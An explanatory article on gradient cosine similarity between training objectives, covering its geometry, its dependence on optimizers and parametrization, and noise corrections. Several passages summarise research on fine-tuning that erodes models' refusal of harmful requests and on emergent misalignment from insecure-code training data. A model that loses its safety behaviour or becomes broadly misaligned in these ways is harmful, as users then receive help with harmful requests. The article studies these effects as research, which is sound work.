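# Gradient cosine similarity as a training diagnostic, and what it cannot show about causes

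## What is gradient cosine similarity, and why is it logged during training?

Gradient cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two loss functions, computed at the same model parameters. It ranges from −1 to 1. Researchers who train one neural network on several objectives often log it alongside the losses. They tend to read a positive value as a sign that the objectives help each other and a negative value as a sign that they interfere. The practice dates to about 2018, when it was used in work on image classifiers and game-playing agents, and has since spread to fine-tuning large language models.

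### Parameters, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A fairly small language model has several billion. Training sets them using a loss function, which takes the parameters and a batch of data and returns a single number that is lower when the model's outputs are closer to what the trainer wants. An objective is a loss function that training tries to make small. The word also covers a loss computed during training only to compare its gradient with that of another loss.

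The gradient of a loss lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. If an entry is 3, raising that parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. A small step of a given length lowers the loss most when it goes directly against the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes such a step by multiplying the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracting the result from the parameters.

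Most large models train with an optimizer that transforms the gradient before applying it. Adam, a common one, rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. The resulting change to the parameters, called the update, can therefore point in a noticeably different direction from the gradient. The cosines in this section all compare gradients before the optimizer transforms them.

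### The inner product and the cosine

To get the inner product of two gradients, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The length of a gradient is the square root of its inner product with itself. The gradient cosine divides the first quantity by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 4) for objective A and (5, −12) for objective B. The inner product is 3 × 5 + 4 × (−12) = −33. The lengths are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(25 + 144) = 13. The cosine is −33/65, or about −0.51, so the angle between the gradients is roughly 120 degrees.

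Multiplying loss B by ten changes its gradient to (50, −120) and lowers the inner product to −330, but the cosine stays at −0.51. This is much of the reason the cosine is useful, since two losses rarely have the same units, but it also means the cosine doesn't show which gradient is longer.

A positive gradient cosine is called alignment, and a negative one is called conflict. Both terms describe the angle between the gradients at one moment in training, whereas interference means a worse result on one objective because training also included another. The term "conflict" can also sound too strong. In the example, both gradients have a positive first entry, so a small decrease in the first parameter alone would lower both losses. Only when the cosine is exactly −1 do the gradients imply that every small step that helps one objective hurts the other.

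The cosine also depends on the current parameter values. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single parameter θ and the losses (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so both losses fall as θ rises, and the cosine is 1. At θ = 5 the gradients are −10 and 10, and the cosine is −1. The gradients conflict when θ is between the losses' minima at 0 and 10, and align when θ is outside that interval.

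### How the measurement works

Training code normally adds the losses together and runs one backward pass, which works back from the total loss through the network to compute the gradient of the sum. To get the cosine similarity between two objectives' gradients, the researcher has to run a separate backward pass for each objective.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of two training signals. Holding the parameters fixed throughout, they run a backward pass for one signal, reset the stored gradients to zero, and run a backward pass for the other. They flatten each gradient by joining the entries for all the network's weight matrices into one long vector, then take the cosine of the two vectors. They also switch off gradient clipping, which shrinks overlong gradients, so that it doesn't alter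 the geometry.

The parameters have to stay fixed because a gradient depends on the parameter values at which it is computed. For this reason, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) does not compare gradient interference between models trained by different methods. The runs drift into different regions of parameter space, so their gradients are no longer comparable.

The cosine can be computed over all of a model's parameters or only some of them. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) takes the gradients from differently worded prompt templates and computes their average pairwise cosine every 1,000 steps, both for the whole model and for each layer. The whole-model cosine is not an average of the layer cosines, because its inner product is the sum of the layers' inner products. Layers with large gradients therefore dominate it, and alignment in one layer can cancel conflict in another.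 Parameters that only one objective uses add to the length of that objective's gradient but not to the inner product, so they pull the cosine towards zero. Du and colleagues avoid this by measuring only the parameters that both objectives share.

*Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) is a good example of careful logging. Every 100 optimizer steps, it computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of two losses with respect to their shared encoder, using the same diagnostic batch for both. It also records the length of each gradient and any case where a length is zero, which leaves the cosine undefined. It then restores the random-number state so the measurement does not affect training. The paper adds that such local measurements do not establish that the tasks help each other.

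Logging gradient cosine similarity takes extra computation and memory. Two additional passes every 100 steps, on batches of the usual size, add about two per cent to the computation of training. Measuring frequently adds far more. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) periodically recomputed gradients for a few general abilities during safety training and removed those directions from each safety gradient. Their supervised training run took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49, about 60 per cent longer, though part of the extra time went on the removal. The first gradient also has to stay in memory while the second pass runs, which takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes per entry.

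### From auxiliary losses to "conflict"

Du and colleagues wanted to know when adding an auxiliary loss helps a network learn its main task. In their setting, only performance on the main task matters, and the auxiliary task is meant to improve it. The usual method adds the auxiliary loss with a fixed weight, which cannot adapt if the auxiliary task helps early in training and hurts later.

At each step, their rule trains on the sum of the main and auxiliary gradients if the cosine between them is zero or more, and on the main gradient alone if it is negative. (A second version scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine and drops it when the cosine is negative.) They proved that, with small enough steps, training under this rule still converges to a critical point of the main loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. The proof does not guarantee speed, and they constructed cases in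 which the rule slows learning.

Some of their experiments support the idea. When they trained networks to recognise pairs of image classes, the cosine was higher for similar classes, such as trimaran and catamaran, than for dissimilar ones, such as traffic light and rock python, for which it was mostly negative. In a set of small grid worlds, an agent learned partly by imitating a teacher that had trained before a 10-point reward was removed from the grid. The agent earned nothing with imitation alone and slightly more than 1 point after 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning alone. Its score levelled off at 1 when the two signals were added together, but averaged 3 when the cosine was used as a switch.

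The cosine rule did worse than plain addition when the teacher had trained on the same task the agent faced, so that following the teacher everywhere was the best policy. Du and colleagues attributed this to noise, because each reading came from a single sample of the reinforcement gradient. On the dissimilar image classes, the rule did not begin to block the unhelpful loss until around step 15,000. They also warned that the cosine is a local quantity, so a negative value at one step does not guarantee that keeping the auxiliary loss will slow learning overall. Even a cosine of 1 offers little benefit, since adding a gradient that points the same way only amounts to a higher learning rate.

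Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, gave "conflict" its working definition: two task gradients conflict when their cosine is negative. They credited Du and colleagues and Suteu and Guo with earlier uses of the cosine, but their aim was different because they cared about every task. Their method, PCGrad, keeps both conflicting gradients and removes from each the component that opposes the other.

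Yu and colleagues hypothesized that conflict between task gradients is harmful when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. They did not consider conflict harmful in itself, because averaging the task gradients should still give a correct direction for lowering the total loss. Much of the later work checks only whether the cosine similarity is negative and omits the other two conditions.

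### Who uses it now

Gradient cosine similarity is currently used in training that combines supervised learning, where the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for its own answers. In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a quick guess, then some reasoning, then a final answer. A supervised loss trains the guess and rewards train the rest. When the cosine between the two gradients is positive, they assume there is no conflict and train on both losses. Otherwise, they drop the supervised loss for that step. In such cases, *CGL* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, removes only the part of the supervised gradient that opposes the reinforcement gradient. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) only measures conflict. It finds a conflict ratio close to 0.5 throughout joint training and takes this as evidence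 that the two kinds of learning persistently conflict, though the entries of two unrelated vectors would also disagree in sign about half the time.

Li and colleagues studied agents that reason and call a search engine within the same piece of text. They sampled 16 attempts per question and compared the gradient from the reasoning tokens with the gradient from the tool-use tokens in the same attempt. The two were nearly at right angles, so their cosine was close to zero. Gradients of the same kind from different attempts, a useful baseline, made much smaller angles. Li and colleagues concluded that joint training forces a compromise direction that suits neither skill. They would therefore separate the two signals, whereas *CGL* counts any cosine of zero or above as compatible and would leave them alone.

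The use most relevant to AI safety is in studying how fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with the gradient of a safety loss, and varied the share of harmful examples in the data. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, −0.09 when half were, and −0.16 when all were. They took this as strong evidence that corrupted user data directly opposes the safety objective. The steady trend is more persuasive than any single value, since all the values are small.

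Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tracked a similar cosine step by step in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found mostly negative values even for harmless mathematics and coding data, whereas Yi and colleagues had found no conflict in harmless data. During training, the cosine oscillated around zero and often fell below it. Zhang and colleagues presented this as a concrete mechanistic explanation of why models lose their safety training.

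### Two different questions

That last step goes from a claim about two objectives to one about where a behaviour came from. People use the gradient cosine to investigate both, and the log looks the same in either case.

One question is whether two training objectives interfere, so that training on one makes the model worse at the other. The trainer has already chosen these losses and can measure them. Whether a particular training signal produced a particular behaviour is a separate question about the history of a single learned trait, to which many signals may have contributed over thousands of steps.

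*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of harmless examples. Training on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did less damage than training on 100 random ones, but the resulting models still complied with more than 52 per cent of harmful requests in every condition tested. Gradient conflict made the loss of safety worse, though ordinary drift during fine-tuning was enough to cause much of it.

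*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradient similarity to look for the source of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case insecure computer code. The paper scores each training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of the model's later harmful outputs, then checks how well the scores pick out the insecure code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method did well on a Mistral model, at 0.865, but not far above chance on a Qwen model, at 0.604. In both cases the experimenters already knew that the insecure code was the cause. Testing whether an unproven signal caused a behaviour requires a second training run, identical except for that signal. The difference in behaviour between the two runs is the signal's causal effect.

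## What does the cosine say about a single training step?

Suppose training takes one step of plain gradient descent on objective A alone. The parameters move from θ to θ − ηg_A, where g_A is the gradient of A's loss and η is the learning rate. To find what that step does to a second objective, B, expand B's loss as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point:

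L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

L_B(θ) is B's loss before the step. The next term, −η g_A·g_B, is the first-order effect, which is how much B's loss would change if its slope stayed constant along the step. The last term corrects for the change in slope. It contains H_B, the Hessian of L_B (the matrix of its second derivatives), and is positive when B's loss curves upwards along g_A. The step then lowers B's loss less, or raises it more, than it would if the slope stayed constant.

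Halving the learning rate halves the first-order effect but quarters the curvature term. If the step is short enough, the first-order effect determines whether B's loss rises or falls, unless the inner product is exactly zero. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so a short enough gradient step on A lowers B's loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative. How short the step must be depends on quantities that the cosine doesn't include.

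### What the lengths add

The first-order effect can be written as −η‖g_A‖‖g_B‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. Take again the gradients (3, 4) for A and (5, −12) for B, whose cosine is −0.51, and a learning rate of 0.001. To first order, a step on A lowers A's loss by 0.025 and raises B's by 0.033. A step on B lowers B's loss by 0.169 and raises A's by 0.033. The cosine is the same for both steps, but the step on A raises B's loss more than it lowers A's, while the step on B lowers B's loss about five times as much as it raises A's.

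A step on the sum of the two losses lowers B's loss by 0.136 and raises A's by 0.008. A's loss rises because B's gradient is longer and dominates the sum. In general, a joint step raises A's loss when cos φ is below −‖g_A‖/‖g_B‖, which is −0.38 here. With the same lengths and a cosine of −0.3, the gradients would still conflict, but the joint step would lower both losses. These cases can't be told apart from the cosine alone, because the threshold depends on the gradient lengths. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) records the inner product as well as the cosine.

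### When a positive cosine still means harm

Let κ be the curvature of L_B along g_A, defined as g_Aᵀ H_B g_A divided by ‖g_A‖². The curvature term is then ½η²‖g_A‖²κ. B's loss rises when this exceeds the first-order gain, η‖g_A‖‖g_B‖cos φ. Cancelling the common factors gives the condition for harm:

η‖g_A‖κ > 2‖g_B‖cos φ

The left side is the length of the step times the curvature in that direction. If both gradients have length 1, κ is 1, and the cosine is 0.0075, then any learning rate above 0.015 raises B's loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order effect lowers B's loss by 0.00075 and the curvature term raises it by 0.005, so B's loss rises by 0.00425 despite the positive cosine. With a cosine of 0.5, the threshold learning rate would be 1.

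Multiplying loss A by ten makes the step ten times longer and can push it past the threshold without changing the cosine. Multiplying loss B by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, because κ and ‖g_B‖ both grow tenfold. If κ is zero or negative, the approximation gives no threshold, and a step with a positive cosine lowers loss B at any step size for which the approximation holds.

### When conflict is harmful

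Yu and colleagues explained why a negative cosine is harmful when their other two conditions, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, also hold. The longer gradient dominates the joint step. Upward curvature then makes the dominant task improve less, and the other task worsen more, than the slopes predict.

They measure the difference in length with Φ = 2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²), which is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. They measure curvature along the joint gradient and average it over the step. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for PCGrad, their projection method, to reach a lower total loss after one step than plain addition of the gradients:

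- The cosine is at or below −Φ.
- The curvature along the joint gradient is at least ℓ, and ℓ is at least ξL. Here L is an upper bound on the loss's curvature, and ξ = (1 − cos²φ)‖g_A − g_B‖² / ‖g_A + g_B‖².
- The step size is at least 2/(ℓ − ξL).

The gradients (3, 4) and (5, −12) don't meet the first condition, because Φ is 0.67 and their cosine is −0.51, which is higher than −0.67. Two gradients of equal length meet it only if they point in exactly opposite directions.

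The theorem is limited by its minimum step size, which is never below 2/ℓ. On a quadratic loss, a plain step that long does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore shows an advantage for projection where the plain step has already overshot. For very short steps that meet the first condition, plain addition lowers the total loss at least as much as PCGrad does.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the conditions held during the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button. They estimated curvature by subtracting the first-order prediction from the actual change in loss. The estimate was positive throughout and rose. Most steps with a negative cosine met the first condition until the agent began to solve the second task, and fewer did after that. This fits their account, but two tasks are a small sample.

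### How large is the curvature term in practice?

In ordinary training of small networks, the second-order effect can be as large as the first-order effect. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when each step uses the whole dataset, the loss's largest curvature in any direction rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that when training uses small random batches, the quantity that settles near 2/η is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) confirms this at a learning rate of 0.01, where 2/η is 200, with measured values clustering near 200 for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 examples.

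Substituting κ = 2/η into the expansion, when A and B are the same loss, gives a first-order gain of η‖g‖² and a curvature penalty of the same size. The average step then does not reduce the loss on the batch that produced it, even though the cosine is 1. The loss still falls over many steps.

Suppose A and B are different objectives, and B's curvature along g_A is a fraction r of 2/η. If their gradients have equal length, the step hurts B whenever r is greater than the cosine. *MergeMix* (2026) measured curvature across four domains of language-model training data and found that each domain's loss curves less along another domain's gradient than along its own. The paper uses this finding to support ranking data mixtures with first-order estimates. At a cosine of 0.05, however, the step helps B only if B's curvature along g_A is below a twentieth of 2/η, and being lower than the curvature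 along B's own gradient does not guarantee that.

First-order predictions are often more accurate for fine-tuning a large pretrained model. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Moving the LoRA parameters along the gradient by up to 0.01, the largest distance in their main test, changed the loss by about as much as the first-order term predicted. The inner product can therefore be a good guide to how one short step changes the loss.

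The cosine is a poorer guide to two steps in a row. A step on A changes B's gradient from g_B to roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, and the cosine measured at the starting point does not reflect this change. The endpoint therefore depends on the order of the steps, and the two endpoints differ by approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that this gap became substantial in more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair they measured, at step sizes where single steps were still predictable. The formula matched the measured gap almost exactly on the same data, with a median ratio of 1.002, but an estimate from one sample failed to predict the effects on another. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) likewise gives second-order effects as the reason same-point cosines fail to detect interference between successive training stages.

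Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) describe such a case in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 during the question-answering stage, yet the full-model cosine between those two domains stayed close to zero. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature of the mathematics loss was four to seven times higher along a direction they had selected as a likely site of damage than along matched random directions. Since the mathematics gradient should be small after training on mathematics, curvature is a plausible cause of the later damage. The evidence is indirect because they measured the cosine in a separate run that trained on all the domains together, while the drop happened in the sequential run.

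### The gradient is not the update

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent. Adam instead divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step, after a correction for starting at zero, the averages equal the current gradient and its square. The division leaves only the gradient's sign, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by about η.

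Suppose g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 3). Their inner product is −3 + 3 = 0, so their cosine is also zero. A plain gradient step on A has no first-order effect on B's loss. A sign step on A changes the parameters by (−η, −η), which to first order changes B's loss by η − 3η = −2η, even though the gradients are orthogonal. If g_B were (1, −3), the cosine would still be zero, but the same step would raise B's loss by 2η.

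The sign step can also raise B's loss when the cosine is positive. With g_B = (1, −2), the inner product with g_A is 1 and the cosine is 0.14, but B's loss rises by η.

For any optimizer, the quantity that matches the step is

change in L_B ≈ g_B·Δθ

where Δθ is the update. A researcher can obtain it by saving the parameters before the step and subtracting them from the parameters afterwards. A negative product predicts that B's loss will fall. Evaluating B's loss on the same batch before and after the step then checks the prediction, and the discrepancy measures the effect of curvature.

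Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) worked out in *MAdam* when this kind of rescaling can reverse the effect on an aligned objective. The inner product of the two vectors is P − N, where P is the sum of the positive entry-by-entry products and N is the total size of the negative ones. Some rescaling can reverse its sign if the largest divisor is at least P/N times the smallest. At a cosine of c, a ratio of (1 + c)/(1 − c) can be enough, which is 3 at a cosine of 0.5 but only 1.015 at 0.0075.

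Liu and colleagues note that Adam's divisors routinely span several orders of magnitude in trained networks. Reversals are therefore possible even for well-aligned objectives, but only if the large divisors fall mostly on the entries where the two vectors agree. They demonstrated a reversal in a synthetic problem with two parameters. On a benchmark of overlapping digits, their corrected optimizer raised average accuracy from 94.08 to 95.11 per cent. This gain is consistent with their diagnosis but does not show how often reversals occurred.

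Momentum also makes the update differ from the current gradient. Adam's running average usually gives the current gradient a weight of 0.1 and all earlier gradients a combined weight of 0.9. In *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect on a street-scene dataset, using a method that combines the task gradients into a direction that conflicts with neither. After momentum, the direction was less aligned with both task gradients. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) also notes that, with high momentum, the update lags behind the conflict-free direction. It therefore matters whether a projection is applied before or after the optimizer.

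Zhou and colleagues also tried turning momentum off. With Adam, this improved the average result of all four multi-task methods they tested, although the variation between runs was large. With Muon, a newer optimizer that equalises the strength of the directions within each update matrix, it made all four much worse. Momentum makes the current cosine harder to interpret because it mixes old gradients into the update, but this mixing also averages out noise.

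Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, adds −ηλ g_B·θ to the first-order change in B's loss, where λ is the strength of the decay. This term can raise or lower B's loss, and it does not involve A's gradient. The product g_B·Δθ gives the first-order effect of the whole step on B's loss, including the effects of past gradients, weight decay and any other training objective. It does not isolate A's share, even when summed over a run.

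For some purposes, the gradient is more useful than the update. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and looked for the parameter directions that most affect what the network has learned. In a network trained on four operations at once, directions taken from the updates had no more effect than random ones, while directions taken from each operation's own gradients had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. Xu concludes that gradients are the right place to look for such directions, but acknowledges that part of their advantage is built in, because the measure of effect uses the same derivatives as the gradient. Xu was studying where features form, however, and predicting how a step changes a loss still requires the update.

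### The cosine depends on the units

A gradient entry is a rate of change per unit of a parameter, so its size depends on the unit. *Symmetry-invariant optimization in deep networks* (2015) states that if a variable grows by some factor, its gradient shrinks by the same factor. If we replace the first parameter θ₁ with 2u throughout the code, where u is a new parameter set to half of θ₁, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the first entry of every gradient doubles.

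Doubling the first entries of the orthogonal pair (3, 1) and (−1, 3) gives (6, 1) and (−2, 3), with an inner product of −9 and a cosine of about −0.41. Halving them instead gives (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 3), with a cosine of about +0.41. The same two objectives, at the same point and for the same model, can therefore be orthogonal, in conflict or aligned depending on how the code parameterizes the model.

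All three cosines are correct, because each describes the step that gradient descent would take in its own parametrization, and those steps differ. In the new units, a gradient step on A changes u by −6η and therefore θ₁ by −12η, whereas the original step changed θ₁ by −3η. This longer move along θ₁ raises B's loss by 9η. For a fixed change to the model, g_B·Δθ is the same in all units, because when the gradient entry doubles, the parameter change halves.

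Adam's rescaling acts like a change of units. Dividing each entry of g_A by its own positive number before taking the inner product with g_B gives the same result as dividing the matching entries of both gradients by that number's square root and then taking the ordinary inner product. This is why a step on A can help or harm B under Adam even when their gradients are orthogonal.

Many networks allow such changes without any rewriting of the code. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights (and any bias) entering the unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number does not change the function the network computes, as *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) explains. But gradient descent behaves differently on the two versions, as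 *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes for ReLU networks in general. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the rescaling changes how fast the incoming and outgoing weights turn relative to each other.

A single unit can show the effect on the cosine. In this example, it has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all equal to 1, and the gradient over these weights is (3, −1, 2) for A and (−1, 5, 4) for B. The cosine is 0. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one changes the gradients to (1.5, −0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 2.5, 8), which have a cosine of 0.83. Halving the original incoming weights and doubling the outgoing one gives a cosine of −0.45, yet all three versions produce the same output for every input.

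Transformers can also be rescaled without changing their output. Each attention head compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so multiplying one matrix by c and the other by 1/c has no effect on the result. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled trained models this way and ranked their attention heads by gradient length. Across 66 tests, a median of only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three, although every predicted label stayed the same. In one model, accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked 15 per cent of heads was 50.92 per cent under one version and 94.84 per cent under the other.

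Kim tested gradient lengths, not cosines, but the rescaling that changes the lengths also changes the angles. The rescalings already present in models seem modest. In eight public models, Kim could balance the paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Rescalings of that size could reverse the sign of a small cosine more easily than that of a large one.

LoRA stores the correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and infinitely many pairs give the same product. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore restrict their results to the particular pair their optimizer used. A cosine computed over LoRA parameters likewise applies only to the pair used, and it may differ from one computed over the full weights.

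*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) describes how to remove this dependence by keeping an explicit rule for measuring length and converting it whenever the parameters change. In the example with u, the conversion divides the first product by 4, which gives −12/4 + 3 = 0 and restores the original cosine. But it only preserves the rule the researcher began with and gives no reason to prefer the original units, so the cosine still depends on how distance between models is measured as well as on the two objectives.

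## How should a cosine near zero be read?

Measured gradient cosines are usually small. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of only −0.16 between the fine-tuning and safety gradients even when all of a user's fine-tuning data was harmful, and many other published values lie within a few hundredths of zero. A reading of 0.02 could come from unrelated objectives, weak but real agreement, or strong agreement that noisy gradients hide. A researcher needs a second measurement for comparison to tell these apart.

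### Random directions

One natural comparison is with the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one. We fix a vector in d dimensions and draw a second vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the axes until the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For large d, about 95 per cent of cosines fall within 2/√d of zero.

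In a model with 270,093 parameters, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0019. In an experiment by Kitkana and Arora (2026), *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, a digit classifier of that size had a mean cosine of 0.0075 between the gradients of two losses, about four standard deviations from zero. With 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.000011, so a cosine of 0.02 would be about 1,800 standard deviations from zero.

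In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) checked the formula on a language model with 14 billion parameters. The cosines between one random direction and the gradients for 195 test items had a standard deviation of 0.0000086. Cosines between random vectors in about 14 billion dimensions would have the same spread.

A high parameter count does not push the cosine of related gradients towards zero as it does for random vectors. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the cosine of two random vectors fell quickly to zero as the number of dimensions grew, but two noisy copies of the same vector stayed aligned. In high dimensions the noise in one copy is nearly orthogonal to the noise in the other, while the part they share still contributes to the inner product.

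### Unrelated gradients are not random directions

A cosine far outside ±2/√d rules out a uniformly random direction, but two unrelated objectives can still produce such a cosine because gradients from the same network share a lot of structure whatever the objectives are.

Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. For a single example, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of x and δ, meaning every entry of x times every entry of δ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The cosine between two such gradients is then a product of two ordinary cosines:

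cos(G_A, G_B) = cos(x_A, x_B) × cos(δ_A, δ_B)

Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two inputs have a cosine of 0.8, and the two δ vectors point in random directions. The cosine between the δ vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.032, so the gradient cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The random-direction formula gives a standard deviation of 0.001 because the matrix has a million entries. The actual standard deviation is 25 times as large, even though the only connection between the two losses is that their examples produce similar inputs to this layer.

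This case occurs in practice. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) reports that gradients in trained networks lie approximately in the subspace spanned by the layers' activations, which has far fewer dimensions than the parameter space.

More generally, let λ_i be the average share of a gradient's squared length that lies along direction i, so the shares add up to 1. If two unrelated gradients both have these shares and have no average direction in common, the standard deviation of their cosine is about √(Σλ_i²). If the shares are equal across all d directions, this is 1/√d. If 100 directions out of a million hold 90 per cent of the squared length, evenly divided, the standard deviation is about 0.09, which is ninety times the value of 0.001 for random directions.

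Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured the spread directly. They trained language models of several sizes on ordinary text and, every 100 batches, inserted 100 examples of an artificial task: comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. They computed a task direction from the gradient on all 10,000 task examples and took its cosine with the gradient of the ordinary text, using only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients.

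This cosine averaged 0.00008 with a spread of 0.02 in the model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.10 with a spread of 0.09 in the model with 20 million. Cosines between random vectors have a spread of 0.02 in only about 2,500 dimensions, and 0.09 in only about 120. Huang and colleagues attribute the small model's values to chance overlap with the task direction, but an average of 0.10 suggests that the text and the task also shared some direction.

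No single threshold works for every model. In the larger model, when a batch contained task examples, the gradient had a cosine of 0.08 with the task direction, four times the spread for ordinary text. In the 20-million-parameter model, 0.08 would be slightly below the average for text with no task examples.

The digit experiment may have the same problem. About a fifth of its readings were zero or negative, but with a scatter of only 0.0019 around 0.0075, we would expect about one such reading in 20,000. Some of the extra scatter may come from real changes in the cosine during training.

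### Noise shrinks the cosine

Training code estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The estimate is the gradient over all the data plus noise, and the noise is often larger than that gradient.

Suppose we measure objectives A and B on independent batches. The noise in one batch is unrelated to everything in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the inner product. It does add to the lengths. If r is the expected squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient, the measured gradient's squared length is on average 1 + r times the true one. The measured cosine is therefore about

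cos(A, B) / √((1 + r_A)(1 + r_B))

*When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?* (Ji, 2026) derives this as a first-order approximation. If r is 9 for both objectives, the denominator is 10, and a true cosine of 0.3 reads as 0.03.

The noise ratio r is inversely proportional to the batch size. With batches nine times as large, r would be 1 and the measured cosine for the same pair would be 0.15. With batches ninety times as large, the cosine would be 0.27. Cosines from runs with different batch sizes therefore cannot be compared without a correction. The ratio also usually rises during training, because the average gradient shrinks faster than the noise as the model fits its data, so a logged cosine can drift towards zero while the true angle stays the same.

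The formula fails if A and B use the same batch, because their noise vectors may then be related. For example, an unusual example in the batch can push both gradients the same way. If the true cosine is zero, r is 9 for both, and the noise vectors have an average cosine of 0.2, the measured cosine is about 9 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.18. That value describes how a gradient step on A would affect B's loss on that batch, but it isn't evidence that the objectives agree over the whole dataset. Sharing a batch keeps the data the same for both losses, but it can create false agreement like this, or false conflict.

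*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a study of language models trained to predict several tokens ahead, explains how to estimate the noise ratio without bias. The method computes the gradients of M separate batches at fixed parameters. The squared length of their average is a first estimate of the signal, and the average of their squared lengths, minus that signal estimate, is a first estimate of the noise. Both need correcting because, on average, the signal estimate includes 1/M of the noise and the noise estimate is only (M − 1)/M of its true value.

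For example, suppose ten batch gradients have an average squared length of 10, and the squared length of their average is 1.9. The first estimate of the noise is 10 − 1.9 = 8.1, so the uncorrected ratio is 8.1/1.9, or about 4.3. Multiplying 8.1 by 10/9 gives a corrected noise of 9. A tenth of that noise remains in the squared length of the average, so the corrected signal is 1.9 − 0.9 = 1, and r is 9, more than twice the uncorrected ratio.

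### Comparing an objective with itself

A researcher can also measure the effect of noise without estimating r, by computing gradients for objective A on two separate batches and taking the cosine between them. Both estimate the same true gradient, so the cosine would be 1 without noise and is about 1/(1 + r_A) with it. When r_A is 9, this cosine is only about 0.1, and a cosine of 0.03 between A and another objective no longer looks negligible by comparison.

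Ji uses these self-comparisons as a correction:

corrected cosine = cos(A, B) / √(self-cosine of A × self-cosine of B)

In the example, this gives 0.03/√(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.3, the true value. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the method in 1904 to correct correlations between noisy measurements.

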